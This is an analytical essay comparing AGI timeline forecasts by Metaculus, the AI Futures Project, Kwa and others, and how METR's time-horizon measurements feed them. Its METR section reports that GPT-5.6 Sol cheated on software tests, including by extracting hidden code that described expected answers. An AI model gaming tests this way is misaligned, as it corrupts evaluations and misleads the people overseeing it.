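E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the work, and v measures how readily that share grows as AI improves. The share follows an S-shaped curve that never quite reaches 100%. In the AI Futures Model, the equivalent curve for coding can rise past 100% to 105%, so that full automation happens at a definite point. Kwa found the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

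A rough calculation shows where his date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of R&D work in January 2026. Software was improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. If that rate simply continued from a starting share of 37.5%, AI would reach 99% on these dates:

| Increase in effective compute that takes the share from 50% to 73% | Date of 99% automation |
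|---|---|
| 4.5-fold (Kwa's fastest) | End of 2028 |
| 17-fold (middle) | September 2031 |
| 67-fold (Kwa's slowest) | May 2034 |

In the full simulation, compute grows more slowly after 2029 and software gets harder to improve, but automation speeds up progress. The median date for automating 99% of R&D is in 2032 (Kwa gives both the middle and the end of the year). That is close to Lifland's all-things-considered date for AC, although the R&D milestone covers more than coding.

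Kwa took the match as a sign that the larger model's conclusions hold in a simpler one. He left out superexponential growth and full automation, both of which would have made his date earlier. His model is most useful for showing that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require superexponential growth.

The model is weaker as independent confirmation. He described his inputs as "basically educated guesses from other AI timelines models and asking around", and his compute projection after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. His starting share implies that AI was already making researchers between 1.3 and 2 times as productive, which no trial had shown. He couldn't test the model on past data because AI did little of the research before 2025. He spent about 15 hours on the exercise and put little weight on the exact year.

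Kwa was more confident about the latest date. He thought any reasonable model would have AI outperforming the best human researchers before 2036, unless people deliberately slowed progress, or growth in compute and staff slowed around 2030 and companies found no new method worth scaling up. The second exception is a large one, because 80,000 Hours expects that by 2032 AI will use so much of the world's chips, electricity and technical staff that it can no longer grow by taking them from other industries. The next training run might then cost a trillion dollars or more.

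## The gap at the end of 2025 after matching milestones and conditions

In December 2025 several forecasts gave dates between 2032 and 2034, but for different events, and some of the dates hold only if nothing interrupts progress. Metaculus forecasters expected general AI in 2033, and GATE gave 2034. Eli Lifland expected an Automated Coder (AC) in 2032, and Thomas Kwa's small model projected that AI would do 99% of AI research that same year.

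The wording of a question alone can move the forecast date by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. As 80,000 Hours points out, occupations are bundles of tasks, so it is hard to see what could justify the 69-year difference.

### The dates side by side

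Both Metaculus dates in the table come from a copy of Anthony's question page saved around 30 October. A later copy, stored by the reference site Longterm Wiki, shows a median of April 2033 for general AI in late February 2026, so the December median was probably also in 2033. GATE is from March 2025, and Kwa's model is from February 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
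| Metaculus, weak AGI | Four short tests, public system | None | October 2027 | Not shown |
| Metaculus, general AI | Harder tests and robotic assembly, public system | None | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 (middle 50%) |
| Manifold copy of the general AI question | Same as above | None | 2036 (mean) | Not shown |
| Combined Metaculus and Manifold forecast | Mixed | None | 2030 | Not shown |
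| Kokotajlo, AC | AI replaces an AI company's coders | None stated | Late 2029 | Not shown |
| Lifland, AC | Same as above | None stated | Mid-2032 | Mid-2027 to 2085 (middle 80%) |
| Kokotajlo, TED-AI | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | None stated | December 2030 | Not shown |
| Lifland, TED-AI | Same as above | None stated | January 2035 | Not shown |
| GATE | AI can do all tasks | Investment follows an ideal plan | 2034 (single run) | None |
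| Kwa | AI does 99% of AI research and development | No wall, no deliberate slowdown | 2032 | None |

Lifland's AC date is slightly uncertain because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives his end-of-2025 median as early 2032, about half a year before the date in his December post.

GATE's 2034 date comes from a single run with every input set to its middle value. The AI Futures Project warns that, for its own models, such a run can differ significantly from the median of many runs with varied inputs.

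Manifold's forecast appears to be three years later than Metaculus's on the same criteria, but Manifold's figure is a mean. The Metaculus forecast gives a 25% chance of a date after June 2045. If those late dates average 2065, the mean of the Metaculus forecast is about 2040. Manifold's few traders were therefore probably forecasting earlier dates than Metaculus, as long as their market accepts dates as late as 2065.

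### From coding to all cognitive work

TED-AI is a much harder milestone than an AI that can replace a company's programmers, which might still be a poor lawyer or a poor judge of which experiment to run next. The AI Futures Project defines TED-AI as a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States if it were placed in today's world with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need only be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

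| Forecast | AC | TED-AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | December 2030 | About 1 year |
| Lifland | Mid-2032 | January 2035 | 2.5 years |
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's inputs | Late 2030 | Mid-2036 | About 5.5 years |

The model's interval is long because a company with automated coders still depends on people to choose research directions and interpret experiments, a skill the modellers call research taste. AI has to improve at this skill too, while a limited supply of chips restricts how many experiments the company can run. With Lifland's middle inputs, better research taste alone would not make progress accelerate, because each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, however, the doublings get faster.

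Lifland thinks the model is too slow at this stage, and he puts the chance of superintelligence within three years of an AC at 60%, compared with the model's 43%. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on this stage than on the date of an AC, and the modellers describe its conversion from research skill to general ability as very rough.

Switching from AC to TED-AI dates moves Lifland from one year earlier than the Metaculus crowd's date for general AI to a year and a half later. Kokotajlo moves from three and a half years earlier than the crowd to two and a half years earlier. The gap between the two forecasters grows from about two and a half years to four.

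GATE already covers all tasks, so its date stays at 2034. Kwa's date would move later, but probably by less than the intervals above, because AI that does 99% of AI research can already do much more than code.

### Robots and public announcements

TED-AI doesn't have to do physical tasks, so a fair comparison should remove the model-car assembly from the Metaculus question. Removing it would make the crowd's date earlier, but nobody asked the forecasters how much earlier. The weak AGI date of October 2027 can't be used as an estimate, because the tests in that question are far easier than matching top experts.

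The follow-up question on superintelligence is a better guide, because a superintelligence should be able to do anything TED-AI can. The answers implied that superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2030, so the crowd's date for TED-AI might be no later than that. This estimate is very rough, because the middle half of the forecast ran from 9 to 135 months after weak AGI, or from August 2028 to January 2039.

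The crowd's date may also need to be later because, as 80,000 Hours notes, the general AI question doesn't require an AI to work independently over long periods or have new scientific insights. If the robot test were removed, an AI could meet the remaining conditions and still fall far short of TED-AI. A crowd date for TED-AI could therefore be anywhere from about 2030 to somewhat after 2033.

The requirement for a public announcement matters less. In April, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that internal models were 1.2 months ahead of public ones, and adding that lead makes the model dates only slightly later. A company that decided to hide a very capable system could make the delay much longer.

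The next table shows the two authors' dates at each of these steps. The third row uses the mid-2030 estimate, so it shows how far the comparison could move. The true position may be anywhere between the second and third rows.

| Step | Crowd date | Lifland compared with the crowd | Kokotajlo compared with the crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC against general AI | June 2033 | 1 year earlier | 3.5 years earlier |
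| TED-AI against general AI | June 2033 | 1.5 years later | 2.5 years earlier |
| Robots removed from the crowd's question | About mid-2030 | 4.5 years later | 5 months later |
| Public announcement added to the authors' dates | About mid-2030 | About 1 month later still | About 1 month later still |

The crowd's date falls between the two authors' dates with the robot test included, but could be earlier than both without it. We therefore can't tell from the published dates whether the crowd or the modellers expected AGI earlier.

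### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Metaculus forecasters have to allow for wars, bans and recessions because they are predicting what will actually happen. By February 2026, the general AI page listed a war over Taiwan and a collapse in AI funding among its top factors, according to Longterm Wiki's copy. The page labelled both as making AGI come earlier, so the list is a poor guide to how much delay forecasters expected from them.

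Most models leave such events out. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2032 if nothing slows AI down. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that rules out AGI by then. AGI arrives on time in half of the remaining 80% of cases, so its overall probability is only 40%. In general:

chance of AGI by year t = (1 − s) × F(t)

Here s is the chance of the slowdown and F(t) is the model's probability of AGI by year t without one. If s is 0.2, the overall chance reaches 50% when F(t) reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. The median moves to the year when that happens, assuming the slowdown still rules out AGI then. If s is above one half, the overall chance never reaches 50% and the forecast has no median date.

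The size of the shift depends on how spread out the forecast is. With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Model has a median of late 2030 for AC and a 90th percentile of 2062. A 20% chance of a very long slowdown would move the median to the date when the original forecast reaches 62.5%. On a smooth curve through those two points, that date is early 2034, about three years later. If the slowdown lasted only three years, the median would move by roughly one year.

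Kwa's date should move less, because he expects a narrower range of outcomes. METR publishes his median without percentiles, so the exact shift is unknown, but it would bring his date of 2032 closer to the crowd's 2033. GATE's date would also move later, further from the crowd's.

In principle, Lifland's and Kokotajlo's own forecasts don't need this correction, because they are all-things-considered forecasts, which the AI Futures Project defines as forecasts of what will happen in the world. But the main reasons Lifland gave for moving his AC date later were possible mistakes in the model and shortages of data, not political or economic slowdowns. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) later stated its dates as conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. If the December dates were implicitly conditional on this too, they are too early to compare directly with Metaculus.

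### The same median with different odds

Someone deciding what to do about AGI may care more about the chance that it comes within three years than about the median date. The table below gives approximate chances, read from smooth curves drawn through the published points. The curves use the median and two quartiles from Metaculus, and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles from Lifland.

| Forecast | By the end of 2028 | Median | After 2050 |
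|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | 27% | June 2033 | 20% |
| Lifland, AC | 25% | Mid-2032 | 22% |

Lifland's forecast and the crowd's are almost the same over the whole range, but they are for different milestones, so the match is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. His is for software that replaces programmers (AC), while the crowd's is for a public system that can also build a model car. If an AI that matches top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI) can also do the coding, Lifland must give it a lower chance of arriving by 2028 than he gives AC, and at least as high a chance of arriving after 2050. Once the milestones match, the crowd gives a higher chance of arrival in the next few years than he does.

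Lifland and Kwa differ in the opposite way. Both have medians in 2032, for milestones that are closer to each other, but Lifland gives about a 40% chance that AC comes after 2035, while Kwa expects such a delay only if progress stalls or people slow it down. In Kwa's model, steeply diminishing returns to software research delay the median only to 2034, and a date after 2036 also requires automation to spread very slowly. The model also gives little chance of 99% automation by the end of 2028, since only its fastest settings produce that result. Some of Lifland's 40% is presumably the chance of a stall, which Kwa sets aside, so the two may disagree less than their ranges suggest.

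Kokotajlo's forecast has a much shorter tail than Lifland's. In December he gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050, while Lifland's curve gives about a 22% chance that even AC, an easier milestone, will not have been reached by then. The two forecasts hardly differ at the early end. Kokotajlo mentioned a 9% chance by the end of 2026, without saying which milestone he meant, and Lifland gave a 10% chance of AC by the middle of 2027.

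### How much of the agreement survives

For AI that can do essentially all cognitive work, the model-based dates ran from December 2030 to January 2035, and the crowd's date was probably in or near that range. That is still substantial agreement compared with Davidson's 2023 model, whose median of 2043 was about a decade later than the crowd's date in 2024. But the tighter match around 2032 and 2033 came largely from comparing dates for an Automated Coder, or automated AI research, with dates for a general AI that needs robots. Few people would have noticed a match if Metaculus had left out the model car requirement, or if Lifland had published only his TED-AI date.

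Lifland and Kokotajlo use the same definitions and the same model, so the gap between their forecasts is a real disagreement. According to the AI Futures Project, both used a median doubling time of 5.5 months for METR's time horizon at the end of 2025, so the current speed of progress doesn't explain the gap. Differences in their other inputs account for about one year of the gap between their AC dates. Lifland also adjusted his median for possible errors in the model and Kokotajlo didn't, which accounts for the remaining year and a half.

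They also expect different obstacles. Lifland worries that companies will run short of training data in areas where artificial data is a poor substitute. Kokotajlo takes seriously that current AI systems learn little on the job and need far more examples than people do. But he thinks it quite plausible that much larger versions of these systems, trained on many more and much longer tasks, could automate nearly all AI research anyway. He thinks they would then help fix both weaknesses.

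Forecasters disagree more widely about what test results mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, for example on FrontierMath's difficult mathematics problems. Yet two forecasters can expect the same scores and give AGI dates decades apart. Epoch AI's example is Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree mainly about how much progress towards AGI a better benchmark score indicates, so matching their milestones and conditions would not close the gap between their dates.

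## 2026: model dates move earlier, Metaculus dates move both ways

Early in 2026 METR released a new version of its time-horizon test, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the new version raised the estimated growth in horizons from 3.3-fold a year to about tenfold. This shortened the estimated doubling time from seven months to 3.6.

The faster trend was the main reason the AI Futures Project moved its dates in April. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder (AC) went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an AC would need, from three years of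 work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Those two changes are enough to explain his new date. In April, his forecast of late 2029 was about three and a half years away. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings that date forward by roughly a year, and cutting the required length to a third brings it forward another six months.

The team had other reasons too. Nine months after its release, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning over $2.5 billion a year. Events were moving about 65% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, a pace that would put AC in 2028. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting even earlier dates for automated research than the team did, though the team gave this little weight.

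### METR runs short of long tasks

The measurement that impressed Kokotajlo was very uncertain. METR put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

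Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

In June, cheating made the problem worse. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The figures in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) show that the model's time horizon depends on how METR counts such attempts.

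| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. The range from 11.3 to 270 hours spans 4.6 doublings. At 4 to 4.5 months per doubling, the choice of rule alone moves an extrapolated date by about a year and a half. Using such points to estimate the doubling time adds a further error.

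The mix of tasks affects measured horizons even more than the scoring does. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as they are on METR's suite, compared with a prior expectation of about four times. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, horizons seem to be a third to a half as long as on METR's suite. A 12-hour horizon on METR's suite could therefore correspond to about 240 hours on the easily checked tasks and four to six hours on the internal ones.

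METR responded by using different tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included five, among them a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in assessing conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). On 20 November, METR published an updated time-horizon chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

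Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. But AI models did worse where the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the old suspicion that METR's coding trend overstates progress on work that a program can't check, but they don't show how quickly the gap is closing.

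### Coding uplift and revenue

By August the AI Futures Project wanted a method that didn't depend on guessing which horizon an AC needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds two, and gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so the authors extrapolate the uplift minus 1:

months to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

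Kokotajlo's middle values were an uplift of 2 now and 20 at AC, with a doubling time of five months. The ratio is 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The other rows in the table each change one of his inputs.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (average in a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 5 months | September 2027 |
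| 1.04 (low end of METR's follow-up trial) | 5 months | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (from the staff surveys, adjusted) | November 2027 |

One advantage of the method is that its date depends little on the uplift assumed at AC. The full AI Futures Model gives an uplift of 32 instead of 20, which delays the date by less than four months. Uncertainty about the required time horizon matters far more. However, nobody has measured today's uplift well. The surveys rely on engineers' estimates of their own speed, and METR's 2025 trial showed that developers can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

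The revenue method extends a different pattern. The leading AI company's annual revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The method starts with a guess at how much a company would earn when it first has an AC, converts that revenue to a score on the index, and then estimates when the company's models would reach that score.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views. The agreement is some evidence that his guesses are consistent with one another, but weaker evidence that they are right.

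The August forecasts include a third author, Brendan Halstead.

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | Median | 90% chance of AC by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### Dates that assume full speed

The authors also settled what they were forecasting. Their documents had implied that the dates allowed for political and other non-technical slowdowns, but they had hardly thought about such slowdowns, and some had assumed the dates excluded them. From August, all their dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible.

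This condition matters more in 2026 than it would have a year earlier. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks in August, and the Associated Press reported in September that it had paused training of its latest models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Metaculus forecasters have to guess how such disputes will end, which the AI Futures dates don't take into account.

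No standard correction makes the dates comparable. A 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out AC for decades would move Kokotajlo's median about five months later, to spring 2028, based on smooth curves fitted to the August percentiles. It would move Lifland's three years later, to about the start of 2033, because he spreads his probability over a much longer period. A two-week pause would hardly change either date.

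### November: progress inside Anthropic

The largest revision of the year followed a METR report on Anthropic, published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

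Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4%.

The team now focused on a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All its members thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. At the start of the year, Lifland's median for TED-AI had been 2035.

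They reached 2027 or 2028 by several routes:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's own figures for how much research it automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
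| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last method needs caution. The authors run their existing model many times, discard the runs that conflict with METR's estimate, and take the median of the rest. But runs that agree with the estimate were very unlikely even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. The model itself may therefore be wrong, in which case the remaining runs are a poor guide to what happens next. The date also moves later when the runs must match the authors' estimate of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

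The straight-line methods avoid this problem but rely on about a year of data, mostly from one company. METR would not have been surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. It published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors, but thought they were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, but thought many of the revisions were months overdue, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their progress. He also noted that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates.

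Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies took their advice, the condition that the 2027 dates depend on would not be met, so a later arrival of AGI would not show that the forecast was wrong.

### Why the Metaculus dates parted

In November 2025 the Metaculus median for weak AGI was November 2027, and late that year the date for general AI was between June and November 2033. By July 2026 the weak AGI date had moved about nine months later, while the general AI date had moved about a year earlier. The figures in brackets are quartiles. The June and October dates come from Metaculus.

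| Date in 2026 | Weak AGI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20 June | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
| 26 July | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The crowd's date for weak AGI moved later, and the lack of a system that had passed the question's four tests could explain this, as it could in 2025. In October 2025 the crowd gave a 25% chance that a system would pass them by January 2026, and none did. Removing that 25% and changing nothing else moves the median from May 2027 to about the second half of 2028, close to the June and July values. Forecasters may also have doubted that a developer would bother to show that one system could pass a chatbot test and a school exam and play an old Atari game.

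Almost none of the general AI forecast had expired in this way, so news of faster progress could move that date more directly. The robot assembly test can't explain the split, because it is part of the general AI question and should have held back the date that moved earlier. Forecasters may have become more hopeful about robots. In October they expected superintelligence in January 2030, 28 months after weak AGI and ten months before the general AI date. A year earlier, the same comparison gave a gap of about three years.

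By October both dates had moved much earlier, and the general AI date had moved by two years in three months. METR's report on Anthropic can't have caused this, since it came out in November. The change in the weak AGI date is less certain than it looks, because its lower quartile, 23 September, had already passed when the page was stored. Either the page's timestamp is too late, many forecasts were out of date, or some forecasters thought a qualifying system might already exist. If the quarter of the distribution before 23 September consists only of old forecasts, removing it returns the median to about mid-2028.

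In October, the crowd put the chance of general AI before 2028 at slightly less than 25%. In the AI Futures forecasts two weeks later, the chance of TED-AI by the same date ranged from 35% to 65%. Some of the difference comes from AI Futures' full-speed assumption, the robot test, and a report that the crowd had not yet seen in October.

### A panel that expects AGI in about 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes what the institute asked them about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

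The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Both medians would be later without that assumption, at around 2057 for the experts.

The panel was much closer to the modellers on the near future. METR's longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months. The AI Futures doubling times from April would give 5.5 to 6.4 hours, less than double the panel's figure. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos Preview had already reached a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

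The forecasts start to differ soon afterwards. At seven months per doubling, 3.4 hours becomes 8 hours in autumn 2027, but the median expert put the date with even odds of reaching 8 hours at 2030, and the median superforecaster put it at 2028.

The panel expects AGI about two decades after that. If AGI required an 80% horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours, eight doublings would remain after the 8-hour mark. Those would take three years at Lifland's pace and less than five at seven months each. For them to take the 20 years from 2030 to 2050, each doubling would have to average two and a half years. Anyone who holds both forecasts must therefore expect a severe slowdown or think that a long horizon on software tasks is far from enough for AGI.

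The panel's definition gives some reason to think the latter. The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. One occupation that depends on trust, tacit knowledge or long experience could delay the date for years after AI had automated programming. METR's November results on judgement also support this view. But TED-AI is a demanding standard too, and the AI Futures forecasts put it decades earlier than the panel's date, so the definition can't explain the whole gap. The rest comes from how much progress towards AGI each group infers from a longer horizon.

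The panel's recent record is a reason to suspect that its dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated that progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Todd's own projections for the end of 2026 were also too slow, although he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a significant possibility. Only AI company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Eighteen months of results can show that people misjudged the pace of benchmarks and products, but they can't test a forecast about how much work will remain once an AI can do a day's programming.

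## Does the agreement come from shared evidence or shared assumptions?

Suppose four people each start at even odds that AGI will arrive by 2035. Each studies different evidence and moves to 70%. Evidence that strong multiplies the odds by 7/3, so four separate pieces multiply them by about 30, and someone who trusts all four people should be about 97% sure. If the four had all read the same article, she should be only 70% sure.

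Most real groups fall between those extremes. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) models forecasters who share part of their information. How far to "extremize" their forecast, here from 70% towards 97%, depends on how much their information overlaps. For AGI, the overlap between the Metaculus crowd's information and the modellers' determines how much confidence their agreement on the early 2030s justifies.

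### How many forecasts the agreement is worth

With dates, what matters is the correlation between the forecasts' errors, ρ. It is 0 if one forecaster's mistake has no bearing on another's, and 1 if they all make the same mistake. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, uses a standard formula for the variance (the average squared error) of the mean of n forecasts, each with variance σ²:

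variance of the mean = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors are independent, the last factor is 1 and the variance shrinks in proportion to n. Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent forecasts that would be equally accurate:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table assumes that each forecast typically misses by eight years.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Four forecasts count as | 1,800 forecasts count as | Typical error of the mean of four | Typical gap between two forecasts |
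|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1,800 | 4 years | 11 years |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 7 years | 6 years |

If forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a crowd of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent forecasters. With a modest correlation of 0.2, even a crowd as large as the one on the general AI question is worth only about five. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low". Jacobs (1995) likewise found in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* that dependent experts are worth the same as an equal or smaller number of independent ones.

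Close agreement can be a sign that forecasts share errors. Two forecasts would typically be 11 years apart if their errors were independent, but six years apart if the correlation between their errors were ρ = 0.7. At the end of 2025, the model-based dates for AI that can do essentially all cognitive work were within about four years of each other. This could mean that the forecasters were more accurate than assumed in the table, or that they shared errors.

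Nobody can calculate ρ for AGI dates, because that would take many forecasts with known outcomes. The formula also uses the same correlation for every pair of forecasts, but Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates, which come from the same model, surely have more in common with each other than with the Metaculus crowd's.

### A stale figure and a cautious guess

One failed forecast shows the difference between sharing evidence and sharing an assumption. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI.

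The organisers had given participants a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the outdated figure, and the same growth from the correct one would have given about $22 billion. If participants did start from the outdated figure, it explains roughly half of the miss, measured as a ratio. The other half came from expecting too little growth. Many participants wrote that they were extending a trend of revenue growing two to three times a year, but it grew about 4.8 times.

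Another thousand participants with the same information sheet would probably have made the same mistake. A correct starting figure would have moved them all closer to the truth, though their forecasts would still not have been fully independent. But it couldn't have corrected the assumption about growth, which made the forecasts too low. Shared assumptions can therefore lead people to underestimate AI progress as well as overestimate it.

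Shared evidence and shared assumptions are hard to separate from the outside. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) points out that someone who sees only the forecasts can't tell which part of each comes from common information. A simple average then gives the common part too much weight, according to *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem* (Palley and Satopää, 2023). One remedy, from *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, is to ask each person for her own estimate and her guess at the average of everyone else's estimates. Metaculus collects only the first, so for AGI the practical alternative is to look at where the forecasts came from.

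### How the crowd and the models are connected

METR and Epoch AI supply most of the numbers behind the forecasting models. The *AI 2027* timeline models and the AI Futures Model both start from METR's time horizons. Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, built GATE, and collected the revenue figures that the AI Futures Project extrapolates. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, left time horizons out of his small model but checked its near-term compute growth against Epoch AI's estimates.

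Whether the crowd used this data is harder to establish. At the end of August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* listed "reliable >50-step agent chains with published evals" among the factors that would bring AGI forward. Some forecasters were therefore watching for published tests of AI agents. METR produces such tests, but the factor doesn't name METR.

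METR's trend also can't explain every early date. The *AI 2027* authors had nearly finished their story before METR published its graph.

Several of these forecasts involved the same people. Eli Lifland helped lead Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters that gave AGI dates in 2022 and 2023. He later co-wrote *AI 2027* and its timeline forecast, and supplied one of the two main sets of inputs for the AI Futures Model. Kwa asked him about one of that model's equations while building the simpler alternative. Epoch AI wrote its review of the AI Digest survey with Lifland's organisation and thanked him for his feedback. Ajeya Cotra, whose work on the brain underlies both Davidson's model and GATE, came third in that survey.

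A well-connected person can distort a group's average without misleading anyone. In an example from Fernandes, three experts privately forecast 1, 5 and 3. The expert who forecasts 5 talks to both of the others, but they don't talk to each other. Each then reports the average of her own forecast and those she has heard. The reports are 3, 3 and 4, so the group's average rises from 3 to 3.33 because every report now includes the central expert's forecast. Among sparsely connected groups, those with this star shape lose the most accuracy.

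AGI forecasting partly fits that pattern, but the people at its centre disagree. Kokotajlo commented on an AI Futures Project post that he and Lifland "have different preferred settings for various parameters", and at the start of 2026 their dates for TED-AI were four years apart. FutureSearch's forecasters used Lifland's method but predicted that a superhuman coder would arrive about three years later than he did.

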